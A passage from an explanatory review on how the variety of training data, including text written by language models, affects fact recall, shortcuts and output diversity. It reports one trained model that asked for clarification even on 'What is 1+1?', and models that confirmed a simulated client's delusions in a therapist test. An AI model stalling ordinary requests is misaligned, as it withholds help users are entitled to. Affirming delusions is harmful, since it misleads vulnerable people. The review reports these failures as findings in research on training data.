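When positions varied, models at levels of 0.1 and 0.2 made severe factual errors on unseen pairings of facts and templates, and further training barely helped. They had trained enough on each fact and each template but had not learned to use them separately, which a random test set would not reveal.

When all templates put the source and target in the same places, low diversity only delayed recall. The model could always find the fact, so it depended less on seeing it in different contexts. A fixed layout can therefore make a fact easier to learn. But the test sequences had the same layout, so this result is no evidence that the model would recall the fact when a user's prompt has a different one.

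### More variety takes longer to learn

Higher diversity slowed factual learning even on pairings the model had seen, so the best level depended on how long the model trained. After about 3,000 steps, factual accuracy on unseen pairings was highest at intermediate levels, where each fact appeared in enough templates for the model to learn it apart from their wording, but not so many that learning stalled. By 4,000 steps the high-diversity models were improving, and by 16,000 they had caught up.

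Accuracy on seen pairings helps distinguish too little training from too little diversity. When a high-diversity model did badly on unseen pairings, it also did badly on seen ones, and more training fixed both. Low-diversity models were almost perfect on seen pairings but failed on unseen ones. A developer who compares datasets after a short run could therefore choose the less varied one, even though the more varied one would do better with more training.

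Larger models still needed diversity. Behnia and colleagues repeated the experiment with one-layer and ten-layer models. Deeper models learned faster, but recall still failed at the lowest diversity level. In a smaller version with three facts and three templates, a deeper model partly overcame low diversity, but it failed with five of each.

The failing models had enough capacity, since the same architecture succeeded with more varied data. As with the shortcuts described earlier, solutions that work only for the pairings in training fit the training data as well as the general solution does. With low diversity, training reached one of these narrow solutions. The experiments do not show whether more diversity rules them out or makes the general solution easier to reach.

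### Why retraining the last layer does not help

A transformer's last layer, the unembedding, turns its internal features into probabilities for the next token. Other researchers had proposed fixing shortcuts by retraining this layer on better data, which would work if the features were sound and the model merely used them badly. To test this, Behnia and colleagues took a model trained at a diversity level of 0.1, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer at 0.9. The model improved only slightly, so its features apparently lacked the information it needed.

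In the reverse experiment, they froze the features of a model trained at 0.9 and retrained its last layer at 0.1, and it performed perfectly on unseen pairings. When they let the features change too, the low-diversity data damaged the features and performance dropped. Good features can therefore support further learning from narrow data, but training on that data can damage them if they aren't frozen.

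To find which parts were responsible, the researchers copied components from the high-diversity model into new models. They held these parts fixed and trained the rest at a level of 0.1, using templates that differed in both positions and filler. After 10,000 steps, the results on unseen pairings were:

| Taken from the high-diversity model | Factual accuracy | Position accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 54% |
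| Last layer | 60% | 59% |
| Attention patterns | 32% | 97% |
| Token embeddings | 5% | 99% |
| Attention patterns and last layer | 83% | 99% |
| Token embeddings and last layer | 89% | 99% |

Either the token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model) or the attention patterns were enough for the model to learn where a fact belongs. To recall the right fact, the model also needed the last layer, but the last layer alone still did not repair recall after 30,000 steps.

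The high-diversity model had trained on at least eight of the nine templates that each fact lacked in the low-diversity data, so its components may carry information that the low-diversity data could not supply. The swaps show which parts need to improve, but not how to get the same improvement from low-diversity data.

The last layer also accounts for much of the extra time that high diversity requires. When the researchers supplied a trained last layer and held it fixed, factual accuracy improved at about the same pace at every diversity level from 0.5 to 0.9.

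### From toy models to pretrained ones

These results come from small models trained from scratch on artificial text. The transformer in *Facts in Stats* has a vocabulary of only 203 meaningless tokens, and Allen-Zhu and Li's main model was trained only on biographies before fine-tuning. Pretraining may reduce the need for variety, as the previous section explained.

*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) provides some evidence for this. Pretrained models first memorised facts by rote, then trained on 50 of those facts of each type, using a single prompt. They could then retrieve other memorised facts, even through different prompts. Later training therefore made facts learned in a fixed form retrievable in these models, although it had not done so in the model trained on single biographies.

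The model must still have learned how to answer in the relevant form. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of a pretrained 410-million-parameter model on the capitals of invented countries. One copy saw the capitals only as statements, while the other saw them in five forms, including questions and commands. The researchers then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new capitals, all in the form "The capital of X is Y."

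Both copies completed that sentence almost perfectly for the new countries. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:", a form neither had seen, the statement-only copy scored 0% and the five-form copy 97.7%. The statement-only copy stayed at 0% even after four times as much training on the new capitals. Earlier practice with currencies instead of capitals raised accuracy to 90%, and even practice with wrong capitals raised it to 64%. The copies had learned how to answer a kind of request separately from learning the facts, which probably helps explain why questions and celebrities worked in the biography experiments.

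Some kinds of rewording help much more than others. In tests with only 5% added variety, different forms of request raised accuracy on the new prompt to 38%, while paraphrased statements left it at 0.3%. The words just before the answer mattered most. In a related run covering several kinds of fact, changing the end of the prompt from a colon to "is" raised the statement-only model's accuracy on capitals from 0.2% to 81%. Twenty paraphrases that all end in "is" may therefore add less than one that ends differently. The five-form copy still scored only 17% on "X's capital is".

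Variety also affects whether a larger model can use a fact. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on invented facts, using either one statement in two fixed formats or 24 varied examples. They compared how often a model's answer included the relevant fact with how often it answered the question. The gap was 26 to 28 percentage points with repeated statements and 3 to 4 with varied examples. More repetition did not consistently help the model apply the facts.

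They also taught the 4-billion-parameter model 20 facts one after another. After the last fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts if it had been trained only on repeated statements, and 46% if it had been trained only on varied examples. In a follow-up experiment, retention depended on how the later facts were taught, while the format used for the earlier fact made no clear difference. As in *Facts in Stats*, narrow training damaged what a model had already learned.

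With longer documents, the value of paraphrases depends on the size of the model and on the batch size, which is how much text the model processes before each update. For *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on scientific papers, legal opinions and medical cases. Nine paraphrases of each document helped models with at least 7 billion parameters when batches were small. They slightly harmed the smallest model. In larger batches, which contained more unrelated text, the benefit shrank and sometimes reversed. This may explain why Allen-Zhu and Li found a large benefit from rewording with batches of 96 sequences, while rewording hurt in a 2024 experiment with batches of 2,048.

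Rewriting the documents as blog posts, textbook chapters, and questions and answers worked better than paraphrasing them. In a test close to OLMo-2's original pretraining conditions, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 42.1% of multiple-choice inference questions correctly after training on the original documents, 41.7% after training on originals and paraphrases, and 50.9% after training on only the reformatted versions. All three conditions used the same number of tokens about each subject, and the reformatted versions contained the exact answers less often than the paraphrases did. The benefit was negligible at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size, so tests on the smallest models may underestimate it.

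The number of wordings a model needs depends on the setting. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li's result as evidence that five versions can be enough, but its own dataset uses 200 to 300 short documents per invented entity in each language to resemble the variety of natural text. It is safer for developers to test accuracy on forms of request left out of training, and to retest as training continues, than to rely on a fixed number.

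## Is text written by a language model varied enough?

A developer can get hundreds of wordings by asking a language model to write the examples. This removes the fixed sentences of a hand-written template but not the repetition, as the near-duplicate exam questions described earlier show. Training on such text can leave another model worse than before. The variety of the text depends on the generator and its prompts, and some generators reproduce the variety of human data fairly well.

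### One prompt, many samples

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* examines 20,000 stories from four current models. Each model received five nearly identical prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each. Just over half of the stories contained the word "lighthouse", and 88.3% contained at least one word from a list of 11 that includes the names Elias, Mara and Elara. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". The name Elias was about 900 times as common as in a collection of recent English novels. A search for exact duplicates would miss most of this repetition, because the sentences differ from story to story.

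Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for the same effect using 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, collecting 50 answers per request from each of 25 models. They compared the answers' embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), where a similarity of 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Combining several generators may therefore add less variety than a developer expects.

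These similarity scores exaggerate the repetition. Jiang and colleagues gave only one reference point, the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used the same data to compare answers that express different ideas in response to the same request, as when one answer describes time as a river and another as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8. The original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after this correction.

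Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the metaphors used a river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so this may be no narrower than what people would write. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect metaphors from people but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so the study has no human comparison. That comparison matters less for a training set, because if four-fifths of the examples share an idea, a model can learn that idea as part of the task, whoever wrote them.

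Changing the prompt helped only partly. Asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, reduced the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and the increase was not statistically significant.

### Why chat training narrows the answers

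A base model, which has only been pretrained, gives more varied answers than the chat model developers make from it. Human preferences may be part of the reason. After supervised fine-tuning, developers often train a model on people's judgements of which replies are better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people tend to prefer familiar text, even when a less typical reply is just as good. They call this typicality bias.

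Their model measures how typical a reply $y$ to a given prompt is by the probability $p_{\text{base}}(y)$ that the base model gives it. Apart from noise, the reward is then

$$R(y) = U(y) + \alpha \log p_{\text{base}}(y)$$

where $U(y)$ is the reply's real usefulness and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Preference training raises the reward but includes a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the base model. The best solution multiplies each base probability by $e^{R(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Substituting the biased reward gives the chat model's probabilities:

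$$p_{\text{chat}}(y) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{U(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If several replies are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the exponent $\gamma$ changes their relative probabilities. Suppose a base model knows nine equally good jokes about coffee and tells one of them 20% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The share of the most common joke rises to 50% with $\gamma = 3$ and to 94% with $\gamma = 7$. At $\gamma = 7$, the model can still tell the other eight jokes, but a developer who samples it 1,000 times would get about 940 copies of the first.

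Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of replies that human raters had scored as equally correct. The raters still found the more typical reply more helpful, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. Equally correct replies can differ in other ways, so some of this preference may be for clearer writing. Because the estimate uses the average log-probability per token, it supports a positive $\alpha$ but can't be put directly into the formula to predict how much a model's output will narrow.

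Much of the narrowing can happen before preference training, so typicality bias can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from successive versions of Tülu 3, on a scale where 100% would mean that the poems had nothing in common. Diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. The larger drop came from supervised fine-tuning, which uses no preference judgements.

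Not all studies find that supervised fine-tuning makes a model's output less varied. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning does not inherently narrow a model's output, which can even be more varied than the data it should match. Whether the output is more or less varied depends on the model and the dataset. If the fine-tuning replies are formulaic, a model that fits them well will become formulaic too.

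The chat format may also reduce variety. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the markers separating the user's turns from the assistant's made answers to open-ended requests more alike. The effect persisted at a high sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. Raising the temperature is also a poor remedy because it acts on one token at a time and makes nonsense more likely along with new ideas.

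### How model text differs from human text

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, compared the two kinds of text on a shared set of questions. They started from Dolly, a dataset of about 15,000 requests with answers written by people, and had 12 language models answer the same requests. The models' answers were about three times as long as the human ones. The researchers then compared variety in several ways:

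- Self-BLEU measures how much of each answer's wording also appears in the other answers. On a reversed scale, where 100 means no overlap, human answers scored 89.2 and model answers 79.6.
- Semantic diversity is the average distance between the embeddings of sentences. It was 0.971 for human text and 0.951 for model text, a small difference.
- Vocabulary growth follows Heaps' law, $V(n) = K n^{\beta}$, where $V(n)$ is the number of different words in a text of $n$ tokens, and $K$ and $\beta$ are fitted to the data. Human vocabulary grew much faster as the text got longer.
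- Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. It is $e^L$, where $L$ is the average loss per token.

The gap is largest in perplexity. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the median was 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on answers from other models of similar size, and 7.04 on human answers. The corresponding losses are about 0.28, 0.96 and 1.95 nats per token, so a model has much less to learn from each token of its own text than from human text. Part of the gap comes from the sampling settings, which made unlikely words even rarer. Longer answers may also explain part of the self-BLEU gap, since they give every other answer more text to match.

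The small semantic gap fits the study's design, because all the writers answered the same 15,000 human requests. The requests supplied most of the variety in subject matter, and the models mainly narrowed the wording. A developer who also has a model write the requests loses that source of variety.

Schaffelder and Gatt then fine-tuned Llama models on the answers. The original 8-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 1.30 on its own new answers to held-out requests (lower means more predictable). Its perplexity on the fine-tuned models' answers was 1.26 after training on answers from Llama alone, 1.38 after training on answers from four different models, and 2.68 after training on human answers. The models trained on several sources also predicted human text better than those trained on one. Using several generators therefore helped, but it closed only a small part of the gap with training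 on human answers. The single source was always a Llama model, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of variety from the harm of training on text from the same model family.

*SlopBench* (2026) compared models with collections of human writing and found that every model's text was more diverse than its human reference. The result depends on the measure and on the human text chosen for comparison, so anyone claiming that model text is less varied needs to specify both.

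### What narrow text does to the next model

The maths experiment in *Verbalized Sampling* tests whether the repetition matters for training. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 competition-style questions for every way of asking, and another model worked out the answers. They fine-tuned three small Qwen models on each set and averaged their accuracy over three benchmarks:

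| How the researchers asked for questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.8% |
| One question per request | 30.6% |
| Five questions in a list | 34.3% |
| Five questions with their probabilities | 36.1% |
| The same, continued over several turns | 37.5% |

Training on maths questions generated one at a time made the models worse on average, and one model fell from 40.7% to 34.5% after training on GPT-4.1's questions. Asking for five at once helps because the model can't fill a list by repeating its most likely answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that also asking for probabilities, which they call verbalized sampling, brings the answers closer to the range the model learned in pretraining. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers in one list, but it measured how many different answers the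 models gave, not their value for training. In the training experiment, the methods may also have produced questions of different difficulty, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.

Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) show the effect a narrow vocabulary can have in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, a study of detoxification, the task of rewriting abusive text politely without changing its meaning. Training requires pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. The researchers took neutral sentences from ParaDetox, a dataset of human-written pairs, and had language models write the toxic versions. They modified the models to prevent refusals and used a sampling method meant to increase variety. They then trained BART, an older and smaller model, on the synthetic pairs and tested it on real toxic sentences.

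The human data contained 390 different insults, and the synthetic sets made from the same neutral sentences contained 293 to 367. The sets differed more in how often they repeated particular insults. One Qwen model used its most common swear word 15,413 times, while the most common one in the human data appeared 6,080 times. After training on human data, BART left 34 different insults in its rewritten test sentences, compared with 36 to 45 after training on the synthetic sets. Its overall score, which combines politeness, meaning and fluency, was 0.481 with human data and 0.428 to 0.459 with synthetic data.

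Pletenev and colleagues attribute the loss to the narrow vocabulary, and the direction of the result is consistent with that. But synthetic sets with more insults did not reliably give better results. The model trained on the set with only 293 insults left 37 in the test sentences, while one trained on a set with 342 left 45. The human training pairs also came from the same dataset as the test, which gave them an advantage unrelated to variety. A second group of synthetic sets, made from negative film reviews, scored much lower, at 0.322 to 0.362. Most of that drop came from lost meaning, because adding insults to an already negative review often distorted it.

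### Rephrasing many pages in one style

Developers can have a language model rewrite a different source document each time, a method now common in pretraining. The content is then as varied as the sources, but the style may still be uniform.

Maini, Dorna and colleagues at DatologyAI (2025), in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, describe BeyondWeb, a dataset that rewrites web pages in many formats and styles. DatologyAI sells data curation, so this is a company's account of its own product. The researchers compared it with plain web text and with mixtures that were 60% web text and 40% synthetic text from other methods. The table gives average accuracy over 14 benchmarks, by the size of the trained model:

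| Synthetic data | 1 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 8 billion parameters, 180 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7% | 56.6% |
| Pages rewritten as questions and answers | 52.5% | 58.4% |
| Cosmopedia, mainly textbook-like text | 52.2% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-Synth, several formats | 54.3% | 61.1% |
| BeyondWeb | 57.4% | 63.7% |

The question-and-answer data helped early in training, but its advantage over plain web text then levelled off, while BeyondWeb's advantage kept growing. The researchers think a model benefits from a new format while learning it, but gains little from more of it afterwards. A separate test with natural web text supports this. Raising the share of conversational text from about 4% to 20% improved accuracy from 43.2% to 44.0%, but raising it to 50% added only another 0.1 percentage points.

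The main comparison does not isolate the effect of style, however. BeyondWeb started from pages selected for quality, while the question-and-answer data came from a less carefully filtered collection. Cosmopedia has only about 27 billion tokens, so the longest run, which needed 400 billion synthetic tokens, repeated it about 15 times. That repetition probably explains some of Cosmopedia's levelling off. Lee and colleagues provide better evidence for varied formats because they held the subject matter constant. As described in the previous section, they found that models learned more from reformatted documents than from paraphrases.

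Using a stronger generator made little difference to rephrasing. When the DatologyAI researchers gave four generators from different model families the same prompt, models trained on the resulting datasets reached accuracies between 48.9% and 49.9%, and the best data came from the generator with the lowest benchmark scores. Increasing the generator's size from 3 billion to 8 billion parameters added 0.4 points. These results are less informative about open-ended generation, where the generator also has to supply the content.

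### Drafting with a base model

If chat training causes much of the narrowing, a developer can generate text with a base model instead. Its drafts are more varied but contain more mistakes. *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of model. A base model writes each draft after seeing three examples, and a chat model then corrects it without changing its theme. In one draft, 45 pupils needed to travel on buses that held 23 each. The base model's answer was one bus, with the other 22 pupils in a van that the question never mentioned. The chat model clarified the question and corrected the answer to two buses.

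On school maths problems, drafts from the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had an average similarity of 0.31, compared with 0.42 for problems from the chat version. The editing step barely changed the variety of the drafts. Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned a chat model with 1 billion parameters on 1,000 problems from each source and tested it on GSM8K, the set of school word problems:

| Training problems | Accuracy on GSM8K |
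|---|---|
| None | 21.8% |
| Chat model only | 17.8% |
| Base model only | 22.4% |
| People (the official training set) | 26.6% |
| Chat model drafts, chat model edits | 25.4% |
| Base model drafts, chat model edits | 29.8% |
| Base model drafts, GPT-4o edits | 35.8% |

As in the maths experiment with verbalized sampling, training on a chat model's problems made the student worse. Having the chat model edit its own drafts raised accuracy by 7.6 points, and starting from the base model's drafts instead added another 4.4, so much of the improvement came from the editing. With GPT-4o as the editor, accuracy was 5 points higher with base-model drafts than with chat-model drafts.

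The combined method's advantage also shrinks when the developer has more examples. When Zhu and colleagues drew the three examples in each prompt from a larger pool, the chat model's data improved, and it matched the combined method's data once the pool reached about 100 examples. Varied examples in the prompt can therefore replace some of the variety that the chat model has lost. On two other tasks, with the 70-billion-parameter models, the chat model's data did slightly better than the combined method's.

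Low similarity scores did not guarantee useful data. Asking GPT-4o to write as different characters lowered the similarity of its maths problems to 0.31, the same as the base model's. But the characters mostly changed the story around the problem, and the student reached only 24%, compared with 33% when a small base model wrote the drafts and GPT-4o edited them. On a coding task, however, the base model's output was less varied than the chat model's because it copied phrases from its examples.

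### A case where synthetic data did not strengthen a shortcut

If a generator repeats common patterns, training on its text might strengthen the shortcuts that models already use. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) tested this with the word-overlap shortcut that HANS was designed to expose. Zhang and Pavlick expected a model trained on synthetic inference examples to improve on MNLI's own test but get worse on HANS.

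One copy of Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, was fine-tuned to classify sentence pairs and another to write them. Six versions of the classifier started with different amounts of MNLI training, from zero to about 392,000 examples. Each was then trained further on 18,020, 36,040 or 73,080 examples, either synthetic or from MNLI.

The expected pattern appeared clearly at only one starting point, 20,000 examples. At the largest starting point, the HANS score fell noticeably but not steadily as the synthetic data increased, so the result was inconclusive. Human data usually helped more on HANS than synthetic data did, or did less harm, but the difference was smaller than the researchers had expected. To check that their test could detect the effect, they selected a biased synthetic set in which sentence pairs had full word overlap if and only if the first sentence implied the second. After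 training on this set, the classifier's accuracy fell towards zero on overlapping pairs where the first sentence did not imply the second.

The composition of the data helps explain the null result. Overlapping pairs were about twice as common in the synthetic data, but the overlap rule was hardly more reliable. With equal numbers of each label, it was right for about 91% of overlapping pairs in the synthetic data and 90% in MNLI. Because overlap was more common, a synthetic set of 73,080 examples would contain about 89 counterexamples to the rule, compared with about 45 in a human set of that size and none in the biased set. The generator had reproduced both the shortcut and its exceptions, and the exceptions teach a model not to rely on the shortcut.

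Unlike a chat model that receives one prompt repeatedly, this generator had trained on nearly 400,000 human examples of the exact task, which gave it a good chance to learn how often exceptions occur. In most conditions the classifier had also seen human examples before any synthetic ones. The experiment covers one model and one family of shortcuts, and Zhang and Pavlick caution that other biases may behave differently. Developers often generate data because they have few human examples, and in that case they can't train a generator like this one.

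## How can surface patterns be detected in the data and in the trained model?

A developer can look for surface patterns in the data before training, or test the trained model for signs that it relies on them. Checking the data costs less and shows directly what to fix. But the data alone don't reveal which patterns a model will pick up, so the trained model needs its own tests. (Narrow training can also leave readable traces in a model's internal activations, as a later section explains.)

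### Patterns that no single example reveals

In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on training Gemini 3 Flash to have a chosen list of good traits. They used the process described earlier to generate chat examples in which an assistant showed these traits. For midtraining, which comes before chat training, they also generated blog posts, emails and research papers that described Gemini as having them.

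The team taught one trait, "appropriate agency", with examples of an assistant asking for clarification when a request was underspecified. Each example was reasonable by itself, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the user asked "What is 1+1?" The team think this "always Y" problem, described earlier, can affect whole traits too.

They therefore built an audit that runs after each round of data generation:

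1. **Scan.** A language model reads batches of examples and lists the patterns of structure, rhetoric or behaviour that recur within each batch.
2. **Cluster.** The pipeline merges similar patterns and keeps those that appeared in more than one scan.
3. **Count.** A language model checks a larger sample of the dataset for each remaining pattern, using a loose and a strict definition.

The scan can find patterns that nobody thought to look for, and the count shows whether they are common enough to matter. In the midtraining documents, the team found many stories in which a character criticised something Gemini had done, then suddenly realised that Gemini was right. They told the generator to avoid this "conversion arc", along with generic corporate praise. A scanning model may still miss patterns that it shares with the generator.

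The team also tested the effect of removing two common patterns from the chat examples. One was the sympathetic openings mentioned earlier, and the other was opening by directly agreeing with or rejecting the user's premise. They had suspected that the sympathetic openings caused poor results on a test in which the model plays a therapist and another model plays a client with delusions. For each pattern, they removed the examples that contained it and retrained the model.

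Each habit became about a fifth less common in the model's replies, with direct verdicts falling from 52% to 41% and sympathetic openings from 26% to 20%. But both filtered models confirmed the client's delusions about as often as the model trained on all the synthetic data, and all three did much better than a model trained on none. The sympathetic openings therefore probably didn't cause the models to confirm delusions. The result also shows that an evaluation can miss a pattern, because the training data affected how the model opened its replies but the delusion score didn't reflect this.

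Both habits remained common after filtering, so the model probably also learned them elsewhere, or the filter missed some examples. Fixed phrases are easier to remove. Murray and colleagues found that Tülu 3 often ended its solutions to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that accompanied this format in more than 100,000 training examples. When they removed the phrase from the data, the model trained on the filtered data never used it.

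### Counting words and training on the cue alone

If a developer already suspects a particular cue, a simple count may be enough to detect it in the data. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) checked how often patent texts mention the name of a category that a classifier might have to assign. Such names appeared in 50% of real texts and 79% to 91% of synthetic ones. A classifier could learn to look for the name instead of using the description of the invention, but the count does not show whether it does. The mentions also did not by themselves explain which categories benefited from synthetic data.

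Another check is to train a simple classifier on only the suspected cue. If it does well, a larger model could do well on the same data without learning the task. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, applied this check to a popular collection of real and fake news. People wrote the articles, but the two classes came from different publishers, much as synthetic classes may come from different templates. The real and fake articles had no subject labels in common, so a classifier that saw only each article's subject label achieved a perfect F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

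A classifier could still separate real articles from fake ones without the most obvious cues. A news agency's name appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Verma removed the name, the subject labels and the duplicate articles, but the F1 score of a classifier trained on the text fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Even without the 1,000 most heavily weighted words, the score was 0.926. The publishers' styles differed in so many small ways that no short list of words could capture the differences.

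### Measuring how well the data cover the range of problems

Counts of words or writing habits can miss repetition when a dataset presents the same few problems in different words. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, 2026) compares a dataset with a reference set that has the desired variety. It represents each text as an embedding, a point in space, with similar texts close together. The fidelity score measures how close the dataset's points are to reference points, and the diversity score measures whether the dataset covers the reference set in the right proportions.

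Let $N$ be the average distance from a point in the dataset to the nearest reference point. Let $W$ be the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the dataset's points would have to move to reproduce the whole reference set. With $\kappa$ as the average distance between two randomly chosen reference points, the scores are

$$\text{fidelity} = e^{-N/\kappa}, \qquad \text{diversity} = e^{-(W-N)/\kappa}$$

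$N$ measures how far the points must move to reach their nearest reference points, but these moves may leave parts of the reference set uncovered. The difference $W-N$ measures the extra movement needed to cover them.

Suppose a reference set is half identical shopping problems and half identical train problems, and the two types are a distance of 1 apart. Two randomly chosen reference problems differ half the time, so $\kappa = 0.5$. If a dataset contains only the shopping problem, $N = 0$ and its fidelity is a perfect 1. But half its points would have to move a distance of 1 to reproduce the reference set, so $W = 0.5$ and its diversity is $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. If 10% of the dataset were train problems, its diversity would still be only 0.45.

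Wang and colleagues varied structural diversity by changing how many human-written problems they used to generate synthetic ones. They built seven datasets, each starting from between 0.1% and 10% of the roughly 7,400 training problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and had GPT-4.1 write similar versions of each problem. The dataset with the fewest originals had 999 new versions of each, and the one with the most had nine, so all seven were about the same size. They then fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on each dataset and tested it on GSM8K.

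Diversity scores had a correlation of 0.973 with test accuracy. The correlation between fidelity and accuracy was −0.67, which was not statistically significant with only seven datasets. The diversity score reflected differences in the underlying problems even though standard clustering methods found no clear groups among the embeddings. But the number of original problems rose from one dataset to the next, so a developer could have ranked the datasets by that number alone. The experiment does not show whether the score can identify the better of two datasets built from the same number of original problems.

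The reference set is another limitation. Wang and colleagues had the models write one new version of every GSM8K training problem and used these versions as the reference, because differences in style between human and model writing would have obscured differences in structure. A developer with only a few original problems can't build such a broad reference set. The score also can't detect a habit that is equally common in the reference set and the dataset, so it does not replace an audit like Google DeepMind's.

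### Testing on templates left out of training

Holding back whole templates for the test is easiest if the generator records which template produced each example. Linjordet and Balog had to infer each example's template by matching question wording and the database relations in the queries, which left some uncertainty.

The following invented example shows how a random split and a template split can lead to different choices. A developer has the birthday dataset described earlier, with 20 templates and 500 names, and is comparing two training methods. Method A goes through the data ten times and method B once. On a random split, A scores 99.8% and B 98.5%, so A appears slightly better. The developer then retrains both models on 15 templates and tests them on the other five, with all 500 names in each:

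| Template left out of training (invented results) | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell me [name]'s date of birth" | 100% | 97% |
| "On what day was [name] born?" | 98% | 96% |
| "[name]'s birthday, please" | 95% | 94% |
| "How old is [name] now?" | 12% | 90% |
| "What star sign is [name]?" | 5% | 78% |
| Average | 62% | 91% |

On the template split, method B scores 29 points higher than method A. Method A handles phrasings that resemble its training templates but fails on two indirect phrasings of the birthday question, a failure that did not show up on the random split.

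The test has 2,500 examples but only five phrasings, so its averages are less certain than they look. The standard error of A's score would be about 1 point if all the examples were independent, but it is about 22 points when calculated from the scores on the five phrasings. The standard error of the difference between the methods, calculated the same way, is about 19 points. The two low scores show that A can fail badly on new phrasings, but the developer needs to test more phrasings to tell how much better B is on average.

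Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a test that generates school maths problems from templates. With 100 problems from 100 templates, a small maths model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between draws. With 100 problems from 10 templates, it was 9.2 points, and a standard 95% confidence interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. According to the textbook formula, drawing $m$ problems from each template multiplies the standard deviation by about

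$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between results on problems from the same template. Qiu estimated $\rho$ at 0.74, which gives a factor of 2.8 for ten problems per template. The actual factor was about 3.5, mainly because the formula ignores the limited pool of templates. For a fixed number of test problems, it is therefore better to use more templates than more versions of each.

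Separating the templates may not be enough if several come from the same source. GSM-Symbolic's 250 templates derive from 100 original questions, and each question has versions at two or three levels of difficulty. When Qiu first divided the templates within each level, between 28 and 37 of the original questions ended up on both sides of the split. Qiu then split the data by original question. Similarly, a developer who generates 999 versions of one problem should keep them all on the same side.

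The drop in performance on new templates can be moderate. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) trained a system to explain the results of formal verification, with four templates for each of 12 categories. The system's soundness score was 90.0% on familiar templates and averaged 82.4% when the researchers left each template out of training in turn. In the categories they singled out, the drop ranged from 3 to 11 points and was smallest where the system could mostly copy from its input.

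Templates from the same generator may still resemble each other more than they resemble real requests. *ReasonSTL* (2026), which trains models to translate written requirements into formal logic, uses two further tests. One uses whole scenarios left out of training, and the other uses about 200 requirements that people wrote in English and Chinese without the templates.

### Changing the cue and keeping the answer

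A minimal pair is two prompts that differ in one respect. If only the surface cue differs and the correct answer stays the same, a consistent change in the output shows that the model responds to the cue.

Murray and colleagues used such pairs to test Tülu 3. In one of its maths datasets, 23% of prompts contain LaTeX, a markup language for formulas, compared with 0.07% in its other maths sets. Many replies in that dataset use a Python package called sympy, although Tülu 3 can't run code and may invent the results. When the researchers added LaTeX to maths problems without changing their meaning, the model used sympy 50% more often and its accuracy fell.

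The researchers also rewrote 1,500 logic questions in a layout that Tülu 3's training data use for extracting information from text. The model's replies became 70% shorter on average, often just a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. To check whether the new layout had made the questions harder, the researchers gave both versions to Qwen2, a model without Tülu 3's training data. Its accuracy and reply length barely changed. Comparing with another model helps distinguish a learned shortcut from a change in difficulty.

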